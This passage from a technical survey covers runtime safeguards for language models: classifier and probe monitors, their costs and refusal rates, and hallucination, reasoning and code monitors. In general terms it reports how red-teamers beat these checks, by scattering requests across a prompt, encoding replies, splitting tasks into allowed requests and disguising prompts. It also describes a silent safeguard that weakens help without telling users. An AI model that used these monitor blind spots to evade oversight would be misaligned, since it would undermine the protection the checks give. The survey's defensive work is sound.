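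The output classifier can stop a reply after harmful information has already appeared. Sharma and colleagues tested about 10,000 complete replies to jailbreak attempts, and the system blocked 96.7% of the attempts. They then cut off the replies at the token where the output classifier would have stopped them. A judging model classified 117 of the shortened replies (1.17% of the attempts) as already containing harmful information. The system never blocked another 3.3% of the attempts, so up to about 4.5% might have given the user something harmful.

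The software around the classifier can also fail. During the team's tests with human attackers, a bug let some of them receive up to 128 more tokens of a reply after the classifier had flagged it. A benchmark of the classifier alone would not have revealed this bug.

### What the 2025 figures measure

| Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, against 14% without classifiers | Attacks that the team assembled, using techniques it had left out of the training data |
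| Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | A random sample of 5,000 real conversations from Claude.ai |
| Computing cost rose by 23.7% | An estimate based on price lists and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges |

Only the refusal rate comes from the classifiers' verdicts on real traffic, and it uses a stored sample. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals, so a few more or fewer would change the figure noticeably.

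All three results are for the chemical-weapons version. The best-known security result comes from a different system, an earlier prototype with wider rules. Human attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on that prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The team later applied its improved method to the wider rules and reduced refusals to about 1.74%.

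The cost estimate assumes that the output classifier processes each complete reply once, rather than token by token. This probably makes little difference, because the classifier stores its earlier computations instead of reprocessing the reply at every token. Input also made up about 97% of the text the classifiers processed, with an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens per exchange.

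The prompt check also blocked more attacks than the online check. In a sample of the human attackers' prompts, about 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone. Adding the input classifier, which checks prompts, reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier, which is the online check, reduced it to 0.5%. The online check therefore caught about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

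### Judging the prompt and the reply together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a weakness in checking the prompt with one classifier and the reply with another. Because neither classifier sees both, an attacker can scatter a harmful request through a harmless-looking prompt, or have the model reply in a code that makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt.

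The team replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which first checks the prompt, then checks the reply in small batches together with the prompt. In new tests with human attackers, the team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions. The attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the older design, and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one.

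The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer by chance about a fifth of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much the design helps, although the design has a clear rationale. The design also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to read the replies.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier

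To reduce computation, the team put a linear probe in front of the more compute-intensive check. The probe multiplies each number in Claude's hidden states by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the paper's example, a probe like this needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's. The average cost per exchange is

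$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ is the cost of the second and $e$ is the share of exchanges that reach it.

Suppose a strong classifier costs 1 cent per exchange, a probe costs 0.02 cents, and the probe passes 6% of exchanges to the classifier. The average cost per exchange is $0.02 + 0.06 \times 1 = 0.08$ cents, so a million exchanges cost \$800 instead of \$10,000 with the classifier alone. If the probe passed on 20%, the cost would rise to \$2,200. The probe's false alarms cost money, but they don't interrupt anyone unless the classifier also flags the exchange.

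The probe's misses are more serious. If 100 of the million exchanges are harmful and the probe sends 95 of them to the strong classifier, which recognises 90% of those, the system catches about 86. The classifier would have caught 90 if it had read every exchange, assuming it recognised the same share of the five that the probe missed.

The formula fits the team's results well. An earlier version used a small language model as its first stage, which needed about a third of the second stage's compute and sent on about 10% of traffic. That version therefore used, on average, about 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. The probe needs almost no compute and sent on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average to 0.055. The formula thus predicts that the probe reduces compute by a factor of 7.9, and Cunningham and colleagues report a factor of about 8.

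Training the probe raised a familiar problem, because the labels covered whole exchanges. If a harmful reply and a harmless one begin with the same words, the ordinary loss pushes the score for that beginning towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. The team instead gave each position a weight based on its raw score $z_t$, averaged over the last 16 tokens:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}}$$

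Raw scores of −3, 0 and 3 get weights of about 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. In a harmful exchange, the probe is barely penalized for giving the harmless opening a low score, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so the penalty is large.

The probe and the second classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Together they outperformed a pair of language-model classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges with human attackers. The team tuned the weights on the same test data, but equal weights did almost as well. This is much better evidence for combining checks than the flawed comparison in the 2024 benchmark.

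### How far costs and refusals fell

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

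The same announcement reports that refusals dropped by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% comes from the 2025 chemical-weapons system and its sample of 5,000 conversations. For the new paper, the team measured a version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that, and both intermediate designs refuse less than the final system.

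The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a check normally scores real traffic without acting on its verdicts. A month of real traffic is far more informative than 5,000 stored conversations. One refusal in 2,000 is very low compared with the 5% limit on false alarms in some tests of open guards, partly because few conversations come near the subject of weapons. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

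The 0.05% figure also includes both correct and mistaken flags. Anthropic describes it as the rate of refusals of harmless queries, which may be nearly true if real attempts to get help with a weapon are very rare. We can't work out from the flag rate alone how many harmful exchanges got through.

### Why Gemini's probes failed on long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden states only for the user's input, so they don't check the reply as Gemini writes it.

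The input can be up to about a million tokens long, for example when a user pastes in a large codebase. Training probes on such long inputs cost 22 times as much as on short ones, so the team wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The simplest design, which averages a score over all tokens, failed almost completely because a short harmful request barely changes the average in a long prompt.

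Suppose each harmful token scores 5, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags averages above 0. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages 2, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens are in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is −0.99 and the probe does not flag it.

A second design, the attention probe, learns to give more weight to important tokens. But the weights still add up to 1, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh the request. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely, as with maximum entropy in the 2024 benchmark.

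The team selected a compromise design for further tests, which calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A short harmful passage can still stand out, but one odd token usually can't set off the alarm.

| Check | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
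| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

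The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found a similar solution that uses the highest scores rather than an average.

The better designs solved the length problem without training on long prompts, but they still missed many attacks whose harmful purpose emerged over several turns. The probe that used the highest running average caught nearly all of these attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

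### Pairing the probe with a prompted model

The last row of the table shows a prompted classifier, a general-purpose model that receives the user's input along with instructions for judging it. It had the lowest error, but a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two. The software passes a request if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. The prompted classifier decides only the cases in between.

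In Google's design, the probe can flag a request by itself, so its confident false alarms go unreviewed. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the second classifier reviews everything the probe marks as suspicious.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of requests, the two checks together had a lower error than either check alone. Most of the error ranges overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The saving is much clearer, since one combination had a lower measured error than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

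Pairing can't help when the probe is confidently wrong about an attack. The selected probe missed 42% of a set of prompts that another Gemini model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

They also report that Google, informed by this research, has deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. But their published results come from test sets. They don't say which design Google deployed, whether a second model reviews its flags, or what the refusal rate is for real users.

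### Wider safeguards on newer Claude models

Anthropic has since extended the two-stage design to cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier. On most interfaces, a flagged request now goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of being refused. Each false alarm is therefore less disruptive, and Anthropic accepts more of them. It chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and expects the model's cyber safeguards to interrupt users more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

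What the classifier blocks depends heavily on its written rules, as the changes to its handling of biology show. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms or lab results. It then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with advice from experts and retraining the classifier. In its tests, the August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remains blocked because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon.

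Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early figures from Anthropic showing that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch. The remainder, up to 5%, is up to a hundred times the earlier 0.05%, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects. Still, the 0.05% describes a narrow weapons check on Sonnet 4.5 and shouldn't be applied to Claude in general.

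### What only live traffic shows

Live traffic shows how often a check interrupts people in practice, where harmful requests are rare. It also shows how much traffic reaches the second stage, which largely determines the cost. A benchmark can't measure either, because its designers choose the mix of prompts.

Real users also find attacks that earlier tests missed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that one jailbreak led to US export controls on the models. Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Because that figure covers a known attack, it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

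Developers can't measure a check's missed detection rate from live traffic, because nobody labels the millions of exchanges it lets through. They need test attacks for that, and the result depends on what counts as a success. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported 11 possible failures after about 74 hours. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted work and that the other ten relied on splitting a task into requests that its policy allows. In four of those ten sessions, the testers got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the missing parts. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can apply its rules correctly and still miss an attack spread across several exchanges.

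### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't repeat the measurements on live traffic because they don't have the conversations or the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues published example rules but reasonably withheld some details of the system to avoid helping attackers. As a result, readers must rely on the company for the refusal rate, the threshold and the judgement of which flags were correct. The classifiers also change between releases, so a published rate can soon be out of date.

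Users can report a false alarm if they know it happened. Interconnects notes that Fable 5's cyber and biology filters tell users when they act. But Willison (2026) pointed out another safeguard in the June system card that would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models. The post Willison links to warns that if Fable stops helping in this way, "you'll never know". A changelog entry of 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 calls this the "initial version" of the safeguard. When a check is silent, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the safeguard intervened, so user complaints can't reveal the safeguard's false alarm rate.

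## Checking facts, reasoning steps and code while the model writes

The online checks on Claude and Gemini screen for dangerous requests and instructions, so neither would flag an answer that dates *Frankenstein* to 1820. Harmful wording is often visible in a partial answer, but wording doesn't reveal whether a year is wrong, and people in the 2024 pilot study could rarely judge a program before it was complete. Researchers have nevertheless built online checks for errors of fact, reasoning and code. The checks on facts use the model's hidden states, the check on reasoning queries a second language model about each step, and the check on code runs a security scanner on drafts that models write before they answer.

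### Predicting semantic entropy without new samples

Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, normally requires sampling about ten extra answers per question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict it from a single hidden state. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it "high" or "low", which didn't require knowing the correct answer. The probe learned to predict this label from the hidden state at the end of either the question or the answer.

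The probe predicted the label with an AUC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and did only slightly worse using the hidden state from before the answer began. An operator could therefore get a warning before the model writes its first token.

The probe predicts semantic entropy, which is an imperfect indicator of error. On familiar kinds of question, it found wrong answers about as well as a probe trained on correctness labels. On new kinds, its AUC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the other probe's, but sampling ten answers still worked better than either. Like semantic entropy itself, the probe is weak at detecting errors that a model repeats in every sample.

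### Finding invented names and dates as they appear

A single score for a question is of little use when a long answer mixes true and false details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token. They concentrated on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because each one occupies a definite stretch of tokens. They labelled the training data in three steps:

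1. Open models answered thousands of prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history, with an instruction to include as many specific details as possible.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for them and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information".
3. The team treated the last two labels as signs of invention and gave every token in an entity the same label as the entity.

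These labels contain many mistakes. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test, Claude found 81% of 904 planted errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The same process labelled the long answers used for testing, so some of the probes' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

The basic probe computes

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A stronger version also trains adapters, small additions to the model's own layers.

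Often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the year in "January 1820". The probe shouldn't have to give the correct month a high score, so the team gradually shifted the training loss from individual tokens to the highest score in each entity, much as Anthropic did for its 2025 classifiers. If "January" scores 0.1 and "1820" scores 0.9, the token-by-token loss is 2.30 for the month and 0.11 for the year, but the loss for the entity is 0.11.

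The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of errors that the probe with adapters catches when it also flags 10% of the correct items.

| Test | AUC, semantic entropy | AUC, linear probe | AUC, probe with adapters | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
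| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The comparison on long answers may slightly understate how well semantic entropy works. The team resampled ten continuations from just before each entity, and Farquhar and colleagues had warned that such continuations can differ in topic even when every fact is right. But the entropy of the token probabilities, which involves no resampling, also reached only 0.71 on LongFact. The simple methods did better on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, 0.94 to 0.92, and semantic entropy matched it on MATH.

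The probes were not trained on any mathematics, so the MATH result suggests that they detect something broader than invented names. A model with its own probe can also check another model's answers, with an AUC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own answers, though the operator then has to run a second model. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise a larger model's mistakes. Training on short answers alone reduced the AUC on long answers by about 0.10, so labelling long answers was worth the expense.

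A false alarm rate of 10% per entity is far too high for stopping answers. If the errors are independent, an answer with 30 correct entities has a 96% chance of at least one false alarm. Highlighting doubtful names for the reader would be a more realistic use.

Obeso and colleagues tried stopping answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When the probe's score for any token passed a threshold, the software replaced the answer with a statement like "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. The team considers this impractical for real use.

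Some false statements contain no invented entity. For example, "Percy Shelley tried to stop the publication of *Frankenstein*" is false, but the person and the book are real. The method was not designed for such errors, but the probes can catch some of them because Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase in these cases.

### Conflicting results from later tests

Some later work builds directly on this approach. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to find invented entities during generation, and other probes to judge how well the model corrects or retracts them. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes scoring every token during generation and finds that running its probes takes little time compared with generating the answer.

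Other results are much less encouraging. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy probes reached AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.67 on six datasets. Four of these datasets put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt, so a method can score well just by recognising differences in wording. On one of the four, comparing the texts without using the model at all gave an AUC of 0.98.

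Low results on such pairs are weak evidence against semantic entropy probes, because a score for the question can't separate its right answer from its wrong one. HaluBench and RAGTruth, where the prompts did not contain the pairs, are fairer tests, and the probes did poorly on both, with results of 0.67 and 0.49 respectively.

Two probes trained on correctness labels reached an AUC of 0.91 on HaluBench but fell below 0.5 on RAGTruth, where each answer should follow from a supplied document. Neither figure is conclusive. The text comparison also reached 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording may explain part of the probes' high score. If the RAGTruth test used 100 answers, the stated fifth of 500, chance alone could easily shift the AUC by 0.1.

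*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a very different result for answers based on supplied documents. A separate model read each answer, and probes on that model's hidden states reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89. But *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that most of a leading detector's success on RAGTruth came from a misleading pattern in the data, and that all the detectors it analysed were close to random on unfamiliar data. Answer length, a strong baseline in the tests by Agnimo and colleagues, could be one such pattern.

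Locating the error within an answer is harder still. Itkin (2026) notes in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* that probes on hidden states score lower when they judge each token instead of the whole answer. Itkin also cites a finding by Snel and Oh that entropy detects the first token of an invented passage fairly well, with an AUC near 0.8, but is close to chance on the rest. The words after a wrong name may fit it well, so a check that misses the first token may not get another good chance to catch the error. Itkin's own detector reached 0.84 by combining evidence from neighbouring words, but it reads the answer in both directions, so it needs the finished text.

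None of these tests repeats the experiment by Obeso and colleagues with the same kind of labels, so they don't refute it, but they do show that an operator can't assume a probe will work on a new task. Confident errors remain especially hard to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that detectors based on confidence or hidden states performed worse the more the model's errors depended on misleading associations in its training data.

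### A second model that reads each reasoning step

A long chain of reasoning can contain errors even if it invents no names. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reasoning Safety Monitor, which uses an ordinary language model with written instructions to look for such errors. Software splits the reasoning into steps at blank lines, or after 512 tokens if there is no break. It sends each new step to the monitor along with the problem and all the earlier steps. The monitor reports whether the new step contains an error. If it does, the monitor names the type, quotes the faulty text and explains the fault, and the software can stop the model.

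The table applies the monitor's six error types to an invented problem. A shop sells 40 books on Monday and half as many on Tuesday, and the model must find the total. The correct answer is 60.

| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The model reads "half as many" as "twice as many" and uses 80 for Tuesday. |
| Logical fallacy | "Sales halved on Tuesday, so the total halves too." |
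| Calculation error | "40 + 20 = 70" |
| Reasoning loop | The model keeps checking that half of 40 is 20. |
| Goal deviation | The model starts discussing book prices and never returns to the total. |
| Premature conclusion | "The answer is 70", with no working. |

To test the monitor, Wang and colleagues collected 2,429 faulty chains of reasoning. Of these, 1,069 contained natural mistakes, and the other 1,360 came from attacks designed to mislead the model or trap it in endless reasoning. Three doctoral students marked the first faulty step in each chain and its error type. The team then drew 100 chains from each of six sources, two with natural mistakes and four with attacks.

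With Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor, the system found the exact first faulty step in 92% of the 600 chains and named the right error type in 87%. The best alternative, a model trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions, found the right step in 74%. Removing the list of error types reduced the monitor's accuracy at finding the faulty step from 92% to 59% with Gemini, but only from 90% to 89% with Qwen3.5-35B.

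The monitor scored lowest on logical fallacies, at 77%. These and calculation errors were the most common mistakes that arose without an attack, but two thirds of the test chains came from attacks, so the monitor's accuracy on ordinary reasoning may be below its overall 92%. The breakdown by error type is also hard to interpret, because the six scores average exactly 92%, as they would with 100 chains of each type, but the paper describes taking 100 from each source.

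On reasoning chains without errors, the monitor raised false alarms in 2.1% of cases on one dataset and 5.8% on another. On ordinary questions, it changed the final accuracy of two models by between −2.7 and +1.8 percentage points, so finding faulty steps did little to either harm or improve their answers. The monitor helped much more under attack. One attack made DeepSeek-V3.2 give a wrong answer in 89% of attempts without the monitor and in 0.5% with it.

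The monitor works in parallel with the model, so it adds little waiting time. Total time rose by 4% under that attack. It fell by 14% on ordinary mathematics problems, which the team attributes to stopping faulty reasoning early. In another attack, which trapped a model in a loop, the monitor cut the average output from 8,192 tokens to 52 and the time from over 428 seconds to less than 4.

The model keeps writing after an ordinary mistake until it is stopped, and total times don't show how far it gets. The monitor can check a step only once it is complete, and the model continues writing during the check. If the check takes two seconds and the model writes 180 tokens per second, another 360 tokens will follow the faulty step. The monitor also receives the whole chain so far at every step, so a 4,000-token chain with 40 equal steps requires 82,000 tokens of input.

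The operator also needs the raw reasoning. Many companies show customers of closed models only a summary of it, so those customers can't add such a monitor themselves.

### Scanning code before the model delivers it

Reasoning models often write a complete program in their reasoning and then copy it into the answer. In *SecReason* (October 2026), Han, Sun and colleagues measured this in six open models on 173 programming tasks. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 52% and nearly 100% of the lines of code in the answer had already appeared word for word in a draft. After finishing the draft, the models wrote between 203 and 6,028 more reasoning tokens on average. SecReason uses this interval to find security flaws and have the model repair them.

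The software parses the draft as it grows and recognises when a statement is complete. It then applies its security rules on two tracks:

- The statement-local track checks each statement as soon as it is complete. It covers flaws visible in one line, such as `verify=False`, which turns off a check on the identity of a website.
- The context-dependent track looks for flaws that involve several statements. It runs when a function or class containing a sensitive operation ends, when a block of code ends, and when the model has finished writing.

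`os.system("ping " + host)` runs a command on the computer. It is safe if `host` is a fixed address, but if `host` comes from a user, an attacker can add another command to it. A scanner therefore can't determine whether the line is safe without tracing where `host` came from.

When a rule matches, the software pauses the model and inserts a warning into its reasoning. The warning names the flaw, quotes the code, suggests a fix and tells the model to preserve what the program does. The model then continues from that point. Each rule can interrupt at most three times.

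The team tested repair on tasks where the model had delivered insecure code at least once in five attempts. The table shows the share of runs that produced a secure, working program, followed by the average number of tokens. In "Repair afterwards", the model receives the same warnings about its finished answer and writes it again.

| Model and benchmark | No check | Repair afterwards | SecReason |
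|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, CWEval | 14.4% / 3,868 | 84.6% / 8,222 | 88.2% / 4,381 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, SecCodeBench | 10.8% / 5,771 | 67.2% / 15,491 | 72.8% / 6,361 |
| Gemma 4 26B, CWEval | 4.5% / 3,556 | 96.1% / 7,414 | 98.1% / 4,569 |
| Gemma 4 26B, SecCodeBench | 8.6% / 3,118 | 77.3% / 7,259 | 81.4% / 4,981 |

SecReason's clearest advantage over repairing programs afterwards is that it uses fewer tokens. The share of programs that are both secure and working is also two to six percentage points higher with SecReason, though for Gemma the difference could be due to chance.

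These results also depend on rules that an AI agent wrote from the two tested models' answers to the same tasks. The rules found 99.7% of the insecure programs. When the agent saw only half of the tasks, its rules found 97% on that half but 7% on the other. With the public rules of Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, SecReason raised the share of secure, working programs from 12.6% to 27.7% for Qwen and from 6.9% to 23.2% for Gemma. Those figures are a better guide to what an operator without task-specific rules could expect. About four in ten of the working programs that the public rules flagged were secure.

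False warnings did less harm during generation than afterwards. The team wrote deliberately bad rules for 15 tasks that the models already solved securely. The share of broken programs rose by at most 4 percentage points with SecReason and by up to 10.7 with repair afterwards. In a sample of 93 runs, the model explicitly rejected the false warning 45% of the time. Models that received the warning after finishing were more likely to treat it as an instruction and rewrite correct code.

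### What a prefix can settle

| Check | Earliest verdict | What it can know then | What it can't know then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | Before the answer | Whether the model's answers are likely to vary | Which answer the model will give |
| Entity probe | During a name or date | Whether the hidden state resembles those at invented entities | What outside evidence shows |
| Reasoning monitor | End of a step | Whether the step seems to follow from the problem and the earlier steps | Whether a later step will correct it |
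| SecReason | End of a statement | Whether the code matches a known flaw | Whether the finished program will work |

A check can catch a wrong date as soon as the model writes it, provided the check has access to the right one. For example, a web search could settle whether *Frankenstein* came out in 1820. Waiting for more text would help only if the model went on to retract the date.

When a check runs while the model is still writing code, part of the program is missing. Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, and the draft starts with `best = 0` and then replaces `best` whenever it finds a larger number. This wrongly gives 0 for a list of negative numbers, but the next line might handle such lists separately. The same prefix can therefore lead to a program that passes its tests or one that fails, and no check can determine which from the prefix alone.

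A security rule avoids the problem because it checks only for a specific flaw, such as a disabled identity check, that is a flaw whatever the rest of the program does. Passing the rule is little evidence that the program works. On SecCodeBench, SecReason reduced the share of Qwen's delivered programs that were insecure from 80% to 3.1%, but the share that didn't work rose from 9.2% to 24.1%. Many of the repaired programs called functions that the installed libraries didn't provide. Matching security rules can't detect this, but compiling the finished program would.

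Similarly, only a post-generation check can establish that an answer omits something important, because the model could still add it before the answer ends. For example, an answer about a medicine may leave out a dangerous interaction even if every sentence in it is true.

### Stopping reasoning that would have corrected itself

Reasoning models try out ideas and reject some of them, so a faulty step doesn't always lead to a faulty answer. The Reasoning Safety Monitor partly allows for this because it is instructed not to flag guesses and questions, such as "Maybe X is true". But a model can also state something false with confidence and correct it later.

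The monitor's false alarm rates don't cover chains in which the model would correct its own faulty step, because Wang and colleagues measured them on chains with no errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 chains, 100 of which contain a faulty step, and would correct 40 of those itself. A monitor that catches 92% of faulty steps and has a false alarm rate of 2% would stop 92 of the faulty chains and 18 of the good ones. About 55 of these 110 chains would have ended correctly if the software had let them continue.

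In SecReason's results, the scanner raised an alarm during the reasoning in 70 of the 564 runs that ended with a secure program. Han and colleagues checked these by hand and found 25 false alarms and 45 real flaws in drafts that the model later fixed without help. The scanner also raised alarms during the reasoning in 299 runs that ended with an insecure program. If those alarms all concerned real flaws too, the models fixed about 13% of the flawed drafts themselves. Software that stopped at every alarm would have discarded the 45 programs the models had fixed, whereas a warning lets the model continue.

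A warning that arrives in the middle of a block of code may make the program more likely to fail. When at least one of SecReason's warnings did so, 26% of the programs didn't work, compared with 9% when none did. Harder tasks may trigger more such warnings, so the timing may not be the cause. An operator could test this by holding each warning until the block ends. There would often be time to wait, because the models typically still had between 372 and 4,274 tokens left to write at the first alarm in an insecure run.

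## Setting an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee

A streaming guard or a probe produces a series of scores, and the operator must choose the score at which the software interrupts the answer. The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues described in July 2026 calculates this threshold from labelled examples to meet a given limit, such as interrupting at most 10% of acceptable answers. It works with any score that arrives in steps, which can be tokens, lines of reasoning or turns in a conversation. If $s_t$ is the score after step $t$, with high values for text that looks acceptable, the alarm sounds the first time $s_t$ falls below the threshold $\lambda$.

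Even when the score is a well-calibrated probability that the answer is good, a threshold on it can interrupt far more good answers than intended. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) give an example in *E-valuator*. Out of 100,000 answers, 99,000 score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5. Because the scores are calibrated, 495 answers in the first group and 500 in the second are good. An operator who wants to interrupt at most 1% of good answers might flag every score below 0.01, but this would interrupt 495 of the 995 good answers, or about half.

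### One number per answer

The monitor flags an answer exactly when the answer's lowest score is below $\lambda$, so the operator can set the threshold using only the lowest score of each acceptable answer in a labelled calibration set. The calculation counts interrupted answers directly, which avoids the problem of false alarms adding up over hundreds of tokens, whether the errors within an answer are independent or come in runs.

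The calculation is called conformal risk control and comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. If there are $n$ acceptable calibration answers and a threshold would flag $k$ of them, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the limit on false alarms. With 99 acceptable answers and a limit of 10%, $k+1$ can be at most 10, so the threshold may flag at most nine answers. The operator sorts the 99 lowest scores and sets $\lambda$ equal to the tenth smallest, which leaves nine below it.

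If a new acceptable answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its lowest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. The monitor flags the answer only if that score is among the ten lowest, and the chance of that is 10 in 100. This holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the scores.

The added 1 stands for the new answer, which might itself be flagged. It matters most in small samples. With 20 calibration answers, an operator who ignored it would allow two flags (10% of 20), and the chance of flagging a new acceptable answer would be 3 in 21, or 14%. The formula allows only one flag, and with fewer than nine answers it allows none.

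Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for any bounded error measure that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, and show that it can fail badly for other measures. The false alarm rate meets this condition because raising $\lambda$ can only add flags. Precision can rise or fall as $\lambda$ increases, because the added flags may be mostly correct or mostly wrong, so an operator can't use this formula to guarantee that half of all alarms will be right.

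### A limit that holds with high probability

The 10% in this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. A particular set can give a threshold that is too high, and with 99 answers this happens almost half the time:

| Rule, for 99 acceptable answers and a 10% limit | Flags allowed | Average false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
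| Limit holds on average | 9 | 10% | 46% |
| Limit holds with 90% confidence | 5 | 6% | 6% |

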